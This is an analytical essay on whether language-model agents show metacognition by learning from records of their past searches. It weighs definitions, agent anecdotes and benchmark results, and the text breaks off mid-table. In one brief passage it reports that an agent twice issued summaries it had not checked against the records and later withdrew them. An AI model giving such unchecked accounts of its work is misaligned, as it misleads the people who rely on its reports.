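# Do language models show metacognition? Judging claims that they learn from their own past searches

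## What metacognition means and what is being claimed about searching

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it, as does a driver who gives up trying to recall a street name and looks at a map. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, first in human memory and later in children and animals. In the past few years, researchers have applied the term to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models now work as agents that search the web, run code or work through a problem over many steps, while the software around them records what happened. Some agents search better when they can draw on records of earlier searches. Whether this counts as a model learning about its own habits depends on what that phrase means, and some meanings require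 far more of the model than others.

### The psychological concept

In the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) credits the child psychologist John Flavell with coining the word in the 1970s, by analogy with "metalanguage". Flavell meant knowledge about cognitive matters such as attention, memory and problem-solving, which psychologists now treat as one part of metacognition and call metacognitive knowledge. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on language models, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) divide it into knowledge of oneself as a learner (being bad with names, for example), of how to apply a mental strategy, and of when and why a strategy is worth using.

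A person can have such knowledge and never act on it. The standard account of how people use it comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, who split thinking into two levels. The object level does the remembering or reasoning, and the meta-level holds a working model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or ends an action. In practice, monitoring means forming a judgment about one's own knowledge, progress or state, such as "I probably do not know this". Control means changing what one does next because of such a judgment, for example by searching, stopping or switching method.

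Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens compare a system that has information about itself but no influence to a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history. The opposite case is a garden sprinkler on a timer, which gets no feedback and so waters the lawn even in the rain.

Metamemory is the part of metacognition that concerns memory: knowing what one remembers and how to retrieve it. Nelson and Narens's theory of metamemory includes how people search their memory. They propose that a person asked for the capital of Finland has a quick "feeling of knowing" before the answer comes to mind. If the feeling is strong enough, the person starts to search memory. If the attempt fails, the person considers the feeling again, along with the time more searching would take, and either continues or gives up. In their data, people with a stronger feeling of knowing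 searched longer before giving up. They list choosing a search strategy and ending a search as control processes.

A judgment can be metacognitive even if it is inaccurate. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. Their judgments were badly wrong, but people still used them to decide when to stop studying. Good performance also does not by itself show that any metacognition took place.

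A historian is looking for a merchant's letter in an online archive. Yesterday the historian typed in broad queries, got thousands of hits and lost an hour. Today the historian remembers this, judges that the broad queries wasted the time, and starts with a surname and a port. Judging yesterday's search is monitoring, and starting with a narrower query is control.

### What a language model has of its past

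A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and in ordinary use the weights stay fixed. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write a call to a model as a mathematical function:

$$f(p) \rightarrow a$$

A language model takes a prompt and returns an answer, and the exchange does not change the model. Apart from what training put into its weights, the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A chatbot appears to remember the last message because its software adds the earlier conversation to each new prompt, out of the user's sight.

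This surrounding software is the scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness). In an agent, it builds the prompts, runs the tools, stores notes and calls the model in a loop. It also produces the agent's "memory" of a past search. While the agent searches, the scaffold logs the queries, the results and the outcome in a search record. Afterwards, it may call the model again, with the record in the context window, to distil a lesson, a short piece of advice stored as text. When a new task arrives, the scaffold fetches stored records or lessons and adds them to the prompt. The model then generates its next query with that text in its context window.

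*MetaReflection* (2024) describes a method for producing such lessons. In experiments with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, one lesson was to include a person's profession when searching for them, to narrow the results. A later round replaced this with more general advice about searching for entities. Lessons can also get worse from round to round, because the feedback is sparse and the model overgeneralises, so the method makes up to three attempts on each batch of tasks.

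A deployed model usually "remembers" a past search only by reading text about it, whereas a historian with yesterday's notes also remembers yesterday. A developer can train the model further on its own records, which changes the weights, but this is a new round of training and doesn't happen during a search. Otherwise, a record of the model's own search enters the context window in the same way as a record of another model's search or a lesson that an engineer typed in by hand.

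It is also hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold around it deserves the credit. If the scaffold decides which notes to keep, when to ask for a critique and when to stop, ordinary code does much of the monitoring and control. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the harness does the "self-reflecting", and they allow that metacognition may arise in the system as a whole and not in any single model. One of their examples is an agent for long web searches with separate monitors built in. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a fast monitor checks whether the agent's reasoning still agrees with the evidence it has retrieved, and where the two disagree, a slower monitor uses records of past experience to propose a correction. The designers built this complete loop of monitoring and control into the agent, so showing that the loop exists is not enough to credit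 the model with metacognition.

### Web pages, stored notes and solutions

"Search" can mean any step-by-step attempt to find something, and researchers who study agents use the word for at least three activities. In a web search, the agent sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the results and decides whether to send another query. In a search of stored notes, the agent or its scaffold looks through saved text for an entry relevant to the current task. This is the closest an agent comes to searching its memory as a person does, except that the notes are stored outside the model and another program could search them just as well.

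An agent searching for a solution tries out steps towards an answer, drops the bad ones and goes back, rather than looking anything up. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with a method called tree of thoughts and a puzzle called the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model proposes next steps and, in a separate call, rates how promising they look. A program outside the model records what has been tried and decides when to backtrack.

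The example also shows why it matters whether the search strategy is in the model or in the scaffold's code. A search strategy is the rule for where to look next, how many attempts to make and when to stop. In tree of thoughts, much of that rule is a textbook algorithm in the scaffold's code. Past records could improve the model's proposals and ratings without changing that algorithm.

A lesson from one kind of search may not apply to another. "Start narrow" is sensible advice for using a search engine but means little in the Game of 24. An agent that uses old records to search the web also has to search twice, first for the right note and then on the web with a better query. If its results do not improve, the note may have contained poor advice, or the agent may never have retrieved it.

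### Four claims

The statement that a model learns from its own past searches can mean any of the following:

1. Search records raise later performance.
2. They do so by changing the search strategy.
3. The change draws on knowledge of the model's own abilities.
4. The model monitors its current internal states.

An agent that answers factual questions and can search the web might need thirty queries on Monday to find out when a small railway bridge opened. The scaffold saves the address of the page that had the answer. On Thursday, someone asks who designed the same bridge. The agent reads the record, goes straight to the page and answers after one step, so claim 1 holds. But when asked about a different bridge, the agent starts with the same vague query as on Monday and takes just as long. Claim 2 fails because the record helped the agent find a page again but didn't change its search strategy.

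The lesson about professions shows how claim 2 can hold while claim 3 fails. If the agent has this lesson in its context window, adds a profession to its queries about people it has never searched for before, and finds them sooner as a result, then its strategy has changed and the change explains the gain. That supports claim 2. But the lesson is about names and search engines. A profession helps to tell apart people who share a name, and this advice would help any other model, or a librarian, equally well. It contains nothing about what this particular model can or cannot do, so claim 3 fails even though the lesson came from the agent's own failures. Criticising a log doesn't require self-knowledge, even when the log is the agent's own.

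Claim 3 requires facts about the model itself. For example, records of several hundred questions might show that this model, when it answers without searching, is nearly always right about chemistry and often wrong about the dates of minor officials. With that tally in its context window, the agent answers chemistry questions directly and searches for dates. This strategy suits this model but would harm one with the opposite strengths. The tally is metacognitive knowledge of the kind Flavell had in mind, and it is standing knowledge, like knowing that one is bad with names. Claim 4 fails because the agent treats all chemistry questions alike, including the occasional one it is about to get wrong, and anyone with the tally could have made the same decisions for it.

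Claim 4 would hold if the agent faced a chemistry question of a type that the tally marks as safe, but searched anyway because of a signal of uncertainty in its processing at that moment. This is the counterpart of the feeling of knowing. The judgment has to depend on the model's own state rather than on how the question looks, since an obscure name makes a question look hard to everybody. It also has to affect behaviour to count as more than monitoring. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may represent information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it, like Nelson and Narens's time traveller.

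Each of the first three claims includes the ones before it, so establishing claim 3 also establishes claims 1 and 2. Claim 4 is separate. A model could monitor its current states without any stored records, and evidence that it does so would not show that it learns from past searches. The full claim that a model improves its searching by metacognition requires all four claims, and they have to be connected. For example, an agent might compare its current uncertainty with the results of past searches in which it was equally uncertain.

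Discussions of claim 4 use two more terms. Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an outsider given the same input could not have. A second-order representation is an internal state that is about another internal state, not merely correlated with it.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether metacognition requires a second-order representation. Proust describes two camps. Monists count uncertainty as metacognitive only when the thinker explicitly judges that he or she is uncertain, while dualists also accept feelings of uncertainty, which they find in infants and in animals such as monkeys. Researchers studying animals faced the same difficulty that language models now raise. In the early experiments, animals received a reward on every trial, and computer simulations showed that simple learning from reward could produce the same pattern of responses as metacognition.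 Experimenters had to design new tests that separated the main task from the behaviour an animal uses to regulate its performance on it.

The dualist position seems easier for a language model to satisfy, but some dualists hold that metacognitive feelings are conscious experiences, which would make it harder. Liu and colleagues hold that metacognition does not require consciousness. Claims 1 to 4 do not require it either, and experiments that probe a model's internal states do not have to settle the question.

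### How researchers use the word

Papers on language models do not distinguish between these claims. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found no clear definition of metacognition in this literature. Papers often use the term when a model merely reviews and revises its output, which Liu and colleagues consider only a loose match to the psychological concept.

The definitions that Liu and colleagues collect differ in what they require of a model. Li and colleagues mean the ability to evaluate one's own competence using internal representations, which is close to claim 4. Lv and colleagues mean assessing whether a model knows something, and either a tally of past results or an internal signal could support that. For Lu and colleagues, "metacognitive confidence" is a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Bilal and colleagues use "metathinking" to cover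 self-reflection, assessment and control of thinking. Zeng and colleagues have a model judge whether a solution is correct, find the faulty step and explain the error. A model can do all of that with someone else's solution, so success at it supports none of the four claims.

Liu and colleagues deliberately cover all these uses, so a method's inclusion in their survey is not evidence that it involves monitoring or control in the psychologist's sense. They conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, though some show tendencies towards it, and they warn against confusing it with simple reflection. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) shows why the warning is needed. Models attempted an open-ended task, reflected on their failures and tried again. Their second attempts were somewhat better but often failed in the same way as the first. A model can therefore improve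 after "reflection" while still making the mistake that the reflection was supposed to catch.

Van Duijn and colleagues address the loose use of "metacognition" by asking the same three questions about each finding: what exactly the system monitors, how anyone knows that it does, and whether the result of that monitoring controls what the system does next.

The most demanding definition in the survey comes from the philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026). In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein asks when people could reasonably hold an AI system responsible for what it does, and answers that this depends on "meta-reflection", the capacity to keep performing as well as one's limits allow by switching to a suitable strategy when those limits change. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that can look five moves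 ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. A program with this capacity would change its rule when it became able to look further ahead.

Steady performance alone does not show this. Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of a test that normally takes an hour. Someone who does equally well in 45 minutes has adapted to something, but doing equally well on paper of a different colour is not evidence of adaptation. The tester therefore needs signs that the change made the task harder and that the system responded, such as a visible switch of tactics, extra effort (for example, longer computing time) or the failure of similar systems under the same change. Liu and colleagues summarise the definition as adapting to changes in the *task*, but Fleig-Goldstein's wording concerns constraints inside the system, such as memory, speed or even the text in a model's context window. An experimenter can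 still test these constraints through the task, for example by lengthening a list the system has to recall.

Applied to searching, the demand separates two agents that claim 2 would treat alike. Suppose an agent's context window has room for thirty pages of results, so a broad first query does little harm, and an experimenter then cuts it to three pages. An agent that now switches to narrow queries meets the demand, but one that always starts narrow because it follows a stored lesson does not, even if it scores higher on average. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that reading beliefs and desires off a model's internal workings will stay infeasible for the foreseeable future, and so designed the criterion to test only behaviour. An agent could therefore pass and still leave claim 4 open.

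## How to read an anecdote about a model that learns from its searches

Most people first meet the idea that a model learns from its own searches in a story, not an experiment. Someone runs an agent, the agent writes something perceptive about how it has been working, and the person posts the log. One authentic log is enough to show that agents sometimes do this. It is much weaker evidence about why the agent did it or how often agents do, and the four claims are mostly about why. Six questions help to work out how much a particular story supports:

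1. Who wrote the account?
2. What prompted the behaviour?
3. What did the agent or its scaffold store?
4. Did later behaviour change?
5. What happened without the note?
6. How many failures went unreported?

### Who wrote the account and what prompted the behaviour

AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies pursue goals that the organisers set. Each agent has its own computer, and the agents share chat rooms. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. At the end of each session of about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to add to its memory file, and the next session begins with that file in the prompt.

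On 25 May 2026, the organisers gave the agents the goal "Improve your memory!". AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) includes the organisers' message and a summary of the day. According to the summary, the agents ended up with nearly identical designs. They replaced their memory files with a short "bootloader" that pointed to a larger archive on GitHub, a site for storing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its file from about 18,000 words to 823.

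Claude Opus 4.7 also diagnosed why its old memory file had failed. During the previous project, the file had contained a rule to scan recent events for its own messages, but the agent still sent duplicate feedback. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves", so a rule has to become a step that the agent takes at a fixed point. GPT-5.5 agreed and wrote a script, pre_send_chat.py, that blocks duplicates by requiring a four-field note before each message. Opus 4.7 split its principles into seven rules to read every session and a separate file of the failures behind them.

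The organisers had suggested much of what looks like metacognition here, where an agent reviews its past conduct, finds a weakness and changes its procedure. They asked the agents to consider external memory, recommended that they research the state of the art, and proposed thinking back to where their use of memory had fallen short. None of the four claims requires an agent to act unprompted, and a student told to review her mistakes can still review them well. But because of the prompt, we can't infer that the agents took up the question by themselves, and the prompt also supplied part of the answer.

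The summary presents the similar designs as independent discoveries, which is doubtful because the agents could read each other's messages. GPT-5.5 replied to Opus 4.7's diagnosis as soon as it appeared. The agents may also have used the same literature. A list of repositories in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes the memory system of another agent, Opus 4.6, as "inspired by MemGPT", a published design that treats the context window like a computer's working memory and outside storage like its disk.

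A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that the text may contain inaccuracies. The organisers' message and the quoted chat are better evidence than the narrative around them, but even an exact quotation only shows what an agent wrote. On the same day, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" had left it unable to work. The cause was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. A wrong diagnosis can be as fluent and confident as a right one, so a reader needs evidence from outside the agent's account.

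Gemini 3.1 Pro produced evidence of that kind. It tried to replace its memory of about 13,500 characters with one of about 4,000, and the scaffold rejected the replacement with a message that gave a minimum of 7,500. Sonnet 4.5 had earlier saved a shorter file. The two results are consistent if the minimum applies only when an agent has to rewrite a memory that has grown too long. Anyone with access to the scaffold could check this more directly than they could check Opus 4.7's explanation of its duplicate messages.

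The same question about prompts applies to first-hand accounts from laboratories. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took nearly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Carlini reports that an agent stuck on a bug "will often maintain a running doc of failed approaches", which is a record of its search for its own later use. But Carlini had told the agents in the prompt to track what they were working on, and had also instructed them to keep extensive progress files.

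Sometimes the agent is following an instruction that the person running it did not write and may not know about. When a developer switches on Anthropic's memory tool for Claude, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to keep the memory folder up to date, coherent and organised. It goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. A developer who never asked for tidy notes could easily mistake them for the model's own initiative.

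### What the agent stored and whether its behaviour changed

Opus 4.7 based its diagnosis on its own failures, but the diagnosis applies to any agent whose memory is text in a prompt. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, replied that it was trying to design around exactly this failure. An engineer could have given all the agents the same advice. The diagnosis therefore doesn't meet the standard of claim 3, which requires knowledge of the model's own abilities.

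The remedy can also fail, because an agent has to remember to run pre_send_chat.py. The agents could not change their scaffold to run it automatically, and the organisers had warned that agents would have to remember to use any external memory they set up. The rule that the script replaced also depended on the agent remembering it, although the script does more once the agent runs it.

The idea seems to have outlasted the day. A stored memory from another Village agent, dated 29 May and published by AI Digest, lists duplicate-message checks that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had each written for a shared toolkit. Opus 4.7's version flags a draft if its Jaccard similarity to a recent message is above 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. This shows that the diagnosis led to more code, but we would need counts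 from before and after to know whether the agents then sent fewer duplicates.

A later profile, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, describes how the agent twice had to withdraw summaries it had not checked against the records. Each time it apologised and "wrote itself a new numbered rule". If this happened after the May exercise, Opus 4.7 had returned to a remedy it had already found inadequate, which would fit a pattern Kozobarich observed across the Village. The agents write documents of lessons learned, fail to return to them and later rediscover the same lessons. Although they can search the Village's history, they have not made the old lessons part of their practice.

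In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Knuth (2026) describes a mathematical search in which the agent did return to an earlier result. In a cube of m × m × m points, each point has a one-way link to a neighbour in each of three directions, wrapping round at the edges. The task is to divide all the links into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had worked on the general case for several weeks when a friend, Filip Stappers, gave it to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to update a file, plan.md, after every program it ran.

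The log covers 31 explorations in about an hour. After the 25th, Claude wrote that simulated annealing, a method of random trial and gradual improvement, could find solutions for particular sizes but not a general construction, and that "pure math" was needed. After trying other approaches, it went back in the 30th to a solution that annealing had found in the 20th and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In the 31st, it turned this into a general construction, which Stappers tested for every odd m from 3 to 101 and Knuth then proved correct.

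Claude judged its own progress when it gave its verdict on annealing, and it changed its method as a result, so the episode contains both monitoring and control. But it took a solution from the earlier search rather than a lesson about how to search. It may not have needed the file, since less than an hour had passed and the old result could still have been in the context window. After every two or three programs, Stappers had to remind Claude to document its progress, and restarts after errors lost some of the results.

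*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller record of an agent changing its search. The team built the agent, also called Organon, at Huawei. It searches for solutions in the form of computer programs and gets up to 100 attempts at each task. In each attempt, a separate language model call, known as a worker, writes a new version of an earlier program, and a fixed evaluator scores the result. Between batches of attempts, the agent reads the log and can rewrite the code that runs the search, including the rules for which programs to build on and what kind of change to request.

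In one task, a programming contest problem called AHC024, the agent had set up several kinds of attempt, including "repair", to fix a defective program, and "explore", to try a different design. When it counted the attempts the workers had received, it found that 28 of 32 were repair and only one was explore, because a rule for sending weak programs to repair had applied to nearly every program. The agent then made the rule's threshold depend on the best score so far, and added a new kind of attempt for designs that diverged from the existing ones.

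This goes further than the Village exercise, because the revised rule directly controlled the next attempts without any agent having to remember to follow it. Ahmed and colleagues kept the agent's complete session, its stated reason for every revision, each activation and withdrawal, and the score and parent of every candidate program. They counted a revision only if the agent activated it and later search used it. This is good evidence for part of claim 2, that a record of past attempts changed the search strategy.

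The count of 28 in 32 does not support claim 3. The agent had found a bug in its own search code, which a programmer with the same log could also have found, and the bug would have skewed the search whichever model did the work. Another task in the same paper, AHC008, comes closer. There the agent sorted past attempts by how many lines the worker had changed:

| Lines changed | Attempts | Attempts that improved the program |
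|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 18 | 11 |
| 20 to 140 | 61 | 24 |
| More than 140 | 11 | 1 |

The agent responded by limiting the size of changes to its leading programs. The workers ran the same model as the agent, so the tally could be knowledge that this model is bad at large rewrites. It could equally reflect the task, since a large change to a finely tuned program is risky for anyone. To find out which, an experimenter would have to give the same programs to a different model and see whether its large rewrites fail as often.

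### What happened without the note

If an agent writes a note and then does better, it might have done better anyway. Mishra-Sharma (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude keep a file of failed approaches while it wrote cosmology software over several days. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* recommends this because later sessions will otherwise try them again. The advice is plausible, but there was no second project without the file for comparison.

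Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of each improvement came after the agent first revised its search. They write the share as

$$\rho = \frac{f_T - f_{k_0}}{f_T - f_0}$$

where $f_0$ is the starting program's score, $f_{k_0}$ the best score before the first revision and $f_T$ the final best score. For AHC024, this is

$$\rho = \frac{2031.20 - 1902.72}{2031.20 - 1896.78} \approx 0.96$$

Nearly all the progress came after the first revision, but that revision came after only two of 100 attempts, and a search that never revised anything would also make most of its progress after the second attempt. On a task about packing circles into a square, where the first revision came after eight attempts, only 1% of the progress followed it. Ahmed and colleagues accept that the timing does not identify a cause, since they analysed one run per task and the revisions accumulated within each run.

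The paper also compares Organon with three rival search systems, using the same language model and the same limit of 100 attempts. Organon had the highest score on all ten contest problems, with a mean of 2,478.6 against 2,056.3 for the best rival. Its narrowest win, by about 0.4%, was on AHC024, the task with the striking count, where it scored 2,262.7 against 2,254.3. But Organon differs from the rivals in more than self-revision. On six of the paper's 21 tasks, for example, Organon's agent added checks that compiled candidates or tried them out before scoring, while the model in the rival systems proposes code without running it. Isolating the effect of self-revision would require comparing Organon with a version that has revision switched off. The paper has no such run, and its conclusion calls for controlled tests of individual revisions.

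*Claude's Epistemic Behavior Changes When It's Made Aware of Its Own Experience*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, compares Claude's behaviour with and without an introspective prompt, but on a tiny scale. The author asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, after the model's training data ended. Claude did not search the web and wrongly said that Maduro was still in power. In a new conversation, the author first asked Claude to notice what was present before it began to construct an answer, and Claude described "a kind of... presence". The author then repeated the question, and this time Claude searched and answered correctly.

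The author suggests that attention to its own experience made Claude notice a gap in its knowledge. Chance could explain the result just as well. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can lead to a search in one conversation and not in another. Suppose that Claude searches with probability $p$ whatever the user says first. The probability of no search in the first conversation and a search in the second is then

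$$(1-p)\,p \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If Claude searches half the time, one in four people who try this will see the same contrast even if the prompt has no effect. The author reports a third conversation, on another account, in which Claude also searched. Including it lowers the maximum probability of a chance result to 4/27, about 15%, which is still far from negligible. The author concedes that the finding is "basically n=1" and could be noise.

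The prompt is a second confound. The author asked Claude to pay honest attention before answering, and admits that this may be a roundabout way of telling it to be careful. A long preamble about something else might have had the same effect. The third conversation isn't a neutral comparison, because it took place on an account where the author had stored instructions about awareness. Claude denied that free and paid users get different instructions, but this doesn't rule out a difference, because Claude may not have that information.

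After a series of prompts about awareness, Claude later told the author that gaps in its knowledge "feel like something" in this state. The author allows that this description may have no connection with what happens inside the model. Claude also helped to write up the method, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on language models. These facts are a reason to want the original logs, but they don't prove that the events did not occur. Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about learning from past searches, since no search record was involved. It would be relevant to when a model decides to search. It might also be relevant to claim 4, if the decision depended on the model's internal state and not on the question's resemblance to recent news.

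A report of no effect needs the same scrutiny. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026), a developer whose company makes tools for coding agents, wrote in July that giving agents search access to transcripts of their past sessions had brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks over many months of testing with and without it, and may even have made the models worse. The company had built a product on the opposite belief, which makes the report more credible than a success story from the same source would be. But the post doesn't give scores, the number of tasks or a description of how the tests worked, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests could have detected a modest gain.

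The result also comes from agents that had other forms of context. At this company, agents write detailed documentation and an explanation of every code change, and they must read the earlier explanations before they start work. theahura argues that they have therefore already extracted whatever was valuable in a transcript, so searching the raw text mostly turns up what they chose to leave out. On this account, the tests compared notes plus transcripts with notes alone. They do not show that records are useless to an agent that has nothing else, or that distilled lessons fail to help. The tests also concern access to a record, which, as the Village shows, agents do not always use well.

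### How many failures went unreported

Someone whose agent ignored its notes has little reason to write about it. If a hundred people had tried the Venezuela experiment and the prompt had no effect, as many as 25 of them could still have seen the contrast between the first two conversations by chance. Those 25 would have had more reason to post, and a reader who saw only their posts would think the effect was reliable.

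Knuth's note reports the failures as well as the success. After Claude had solved the odd sizes, Stappers asked it to continue with the even ones. It got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. In another attempt of about four hours, it spent the last part mostly on speeding up its search instead of looking for a construction, and progress improved when Stappers suggested a different solver. Claude had recognised while working on the odd sizes that faster searching would not give a general answer, but it apparently did not recognise this on the even ones. The first log alone would have given far too favourable an impression of how reliably Claude monitors its progress.

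Ahmed and colleagues report all 21 of their tasks, including three on which a rival did better. They also list faults in the agent's revisions. On one task, a rule meant to keep the best programs kept the five weakest until the agent corrected it. On another, the agent never detected a sign error in a comparison that guided its choice of attempts. It removed or reversed an earlier revision on 12 tasks. Because the paper covers every task, readers can tell how often Organon withdrew a change in these runs, which a selection of its best diagnoses would not show.

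Every week, agents at Theahura's company review its work and propose changes to their standing instructions. Staff accept fewer than 20% of the proposals, and Theahura concludes that the rest would have made the model worse. But the acceptance rate measures only staff approval. Some rejected changes might have been harmless or even useful, and nobody ran the agents with them to find out. Theahura also reports never seeing an agent remove anything from its memory in thousands of sessions. Organon's agent, however, repeatedly rewrote its stored lessons and withdrew its own changes, so Theahura's observation may reflect the company's set-up more than what agents can do.

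Counting failures can establish how often a behaviour occurs in a given setting. But if every agent that wrote a lesson and then improved also had another attempt and more time, even a thousand accurate accounts cannot establish that the lessons helped, because the extra attempt and time might explain all of the improvement.

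## Measuring whether records of past searches improve later ones

To test claim 1, that search records raise later performance, an experimenter has the same agent attempt the same tasks with and without the records and compares the scores. Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, writes the value of a single lesson $e$ for a question $q$ as

$$\Delta(e; q, M) = R(A(q, M, e)) - R(A(q, M, \varnothing))$$

where $A$ is the agent, $M$ is the store of text it searches, $R$ is the score its answer receives and $\varnothing$ means no lesson. Claim 1 holds for an agent if this difference is positive on average over new tasks. The same lesson can help with one question and hurt with the next, so an average gain may hide a good deal of harm.

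### From a search to a lesson

Most systems that learn from their records follow roughly the same procedure. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a typical version:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent works on a task | The model chooses each action, with the tools the scaffold provides |
| Log | The scaffold saves the actions and results | Scaffold |
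| Judge | A model labels the attempt a success or a failure | Model, when the scaffold asks |
| Distil | A model writes a few short lessons | Model, in a form the scaffold's prompt prescribes |
| Store | The scaffold adds the lessons to a file | Scaffold |
| Retrieve | The scaffold finds lessons from similar tasks | Scaffold |
| Act | The agent works on a new task with those lessons in its prompt | Model |

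The scaffold retrieves lessons from past tasks automatically, without the model deciding to look for them. It converts each new task into a list of numbers that represents the task's meaning, finds the stored tasks with the closest numbers, and pastes in their lessons. Some other designs give the model more control, for example by letting it rewrite or delete what it has stored.

Judging is the step that most resembles monitoring. On a set of online shopping tasks, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 72.7% of attempts correctly without seeing the right answers. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated better and worse judges by flipping a share of the correct labels. The agent's success rate was nearly the same with a 70% accurate judge as with a 90% accurate one, and was highest with a perfect judge. The agent therefore benefits from its lessons even when it often misjudges whether it succeeded,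 so accurate self-assessment probably explains little of the gain.

### Lessons about how to search

*R²-Mem* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons about how to search, whereas many systems store lessons about the subject of a task, such as how to use a particular website. Its agent answers questions about stored text, such as the log of a months-long conversation, by searching that text. The agent builds on an existing one, GAM, which works in rounds. In each round, the model plans what information it needs and whether to look for it by keyword, by meaning or by page. The scaffold runs the search, and the model merges the results into a working summary. The model then decides whether the summary is enough to answer the question. If not, it writes a new request and starts another round.

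In one logged search, the question was when a woman called Gina opened her online clothing store. The first round narrowed the date to between 29 January and 16 March 2023. The model judged that this was not enough and decided to continue, which is a form of control. It asked for the exact date and found 16 March in the second round.

Wang and colleagues score each step of a search separately, because a successful search can include wasteful steps and a failed one can include good ones. The evaluator, OpenAI's model GPT-4o, scores the planning on four criteria, including whether the plan covers the information needed and whether it avoids repetition. It scores the decision to stop or continue on another four. Each criterion is worth 0 to 3 points, so each part can earn up to 12. In the best-performing setting, a part with more than 10 points counts as good and one with fewer than 5 as bad,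 and the scaffold discards everything in between. GPT-4o is also given the correct answer to the question, so this is closer to external grading than to an agent judging its own work.

The smaller model that ran the searches then turns each good or bad step into a lesson of the form "if this situation, then this strategy", leaving out names and other particulars. One lesson came from a question about the date of a charity race, where the summary said only that the race took place "last Saturday". Under this lesson, the model keeps searching when the question asks for a specific detail and the summary has only a relative description, and it uses that description in the next request. Another lesson has the model treat a question about how long a friendship has lasted as one search for a time span, not as separate events. A librarian could use either lesson, so neither supports claim 3.

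The main test used LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about each. Wang and colleagues collected lessons from one conversation with 152 questions and tested them on the other nine, which have 1,388. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the agent produced. The table gives F1 out of 100 and the average number of search rounds for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, measured in billions of weights.

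| Model size | GAM, no lessons | Lessons, GPT-4o as judge | Lessons, small model as judge | Rounds, without and with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 32.00 | 39.24 | 38.09 | 2.47, 1.97 |
| 7 billion | 45.77 | 51.35 | 49.76 | 1.84, 1.52 |
| 14 billion | 52.99 | 55.36 | 54.93 | 1.55, 1.47 |

With lessons, all three models gave better answers in fewer rounds. The small models did nearly as well when they replaced GPT-4o as the judge. But the gain was 7.2 points for the smallest model and only 2.4 for the largest, which is itself much smaller than the models in today's leading agents. The gain also depends on the test. On HotpotQA questions buried in 448,000 tokens of text (tokens are the word fragments that models process), the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.61 without lessons and 44.69 with them. The paper's table lists this as an improvement of 5.28%, but the increase between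 the two scores is 0.2%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the 7-billion-parameter model. Weighting their scores for each question type by the number of questions gives overall scores of about 45.9 when the scaffold pastes in raw steps without distilling them, 49.3 with lessons from good steps only and 50.9 with lessons from bad steps only. The raw steps added almost nothing, since GAM scored 45.8 without them. This fits theahura's report that access to raw transcripts brought no benefit. Lessons from bad steps were somewhat more useful than lessons from good ones, but either kind alone gave most of the gain.

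More than half of the overall gain, 3.2 of 5.6 points, came from questions about time, which make up a fifth of the test. The 7-billion model's score on these questions rose from 31.10 to 46.76. GAM did worse on them with the 7-billion model than with the 3-billion one, which scored 34.78. The lessons may therefore have fixed a weakness specific to one set-up more than they improved searching in general.

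### When a lesson should be allowed to change an answer

Li reran GAM and R²-Mem on the same nine conversations and on two other sets of questions, and got a less favourable result. In the table below, the NarrativeQA questions are about whole books and film scripts, and the HotpotQA rows differ in how much text surrounds the answer.

| Test and model | GAM, no lessons | R²-Mem | CAVE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
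| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5 3 billion | 30.39 | 32.88 | 34.65 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 44.76 | 43.15 | 46.63 |
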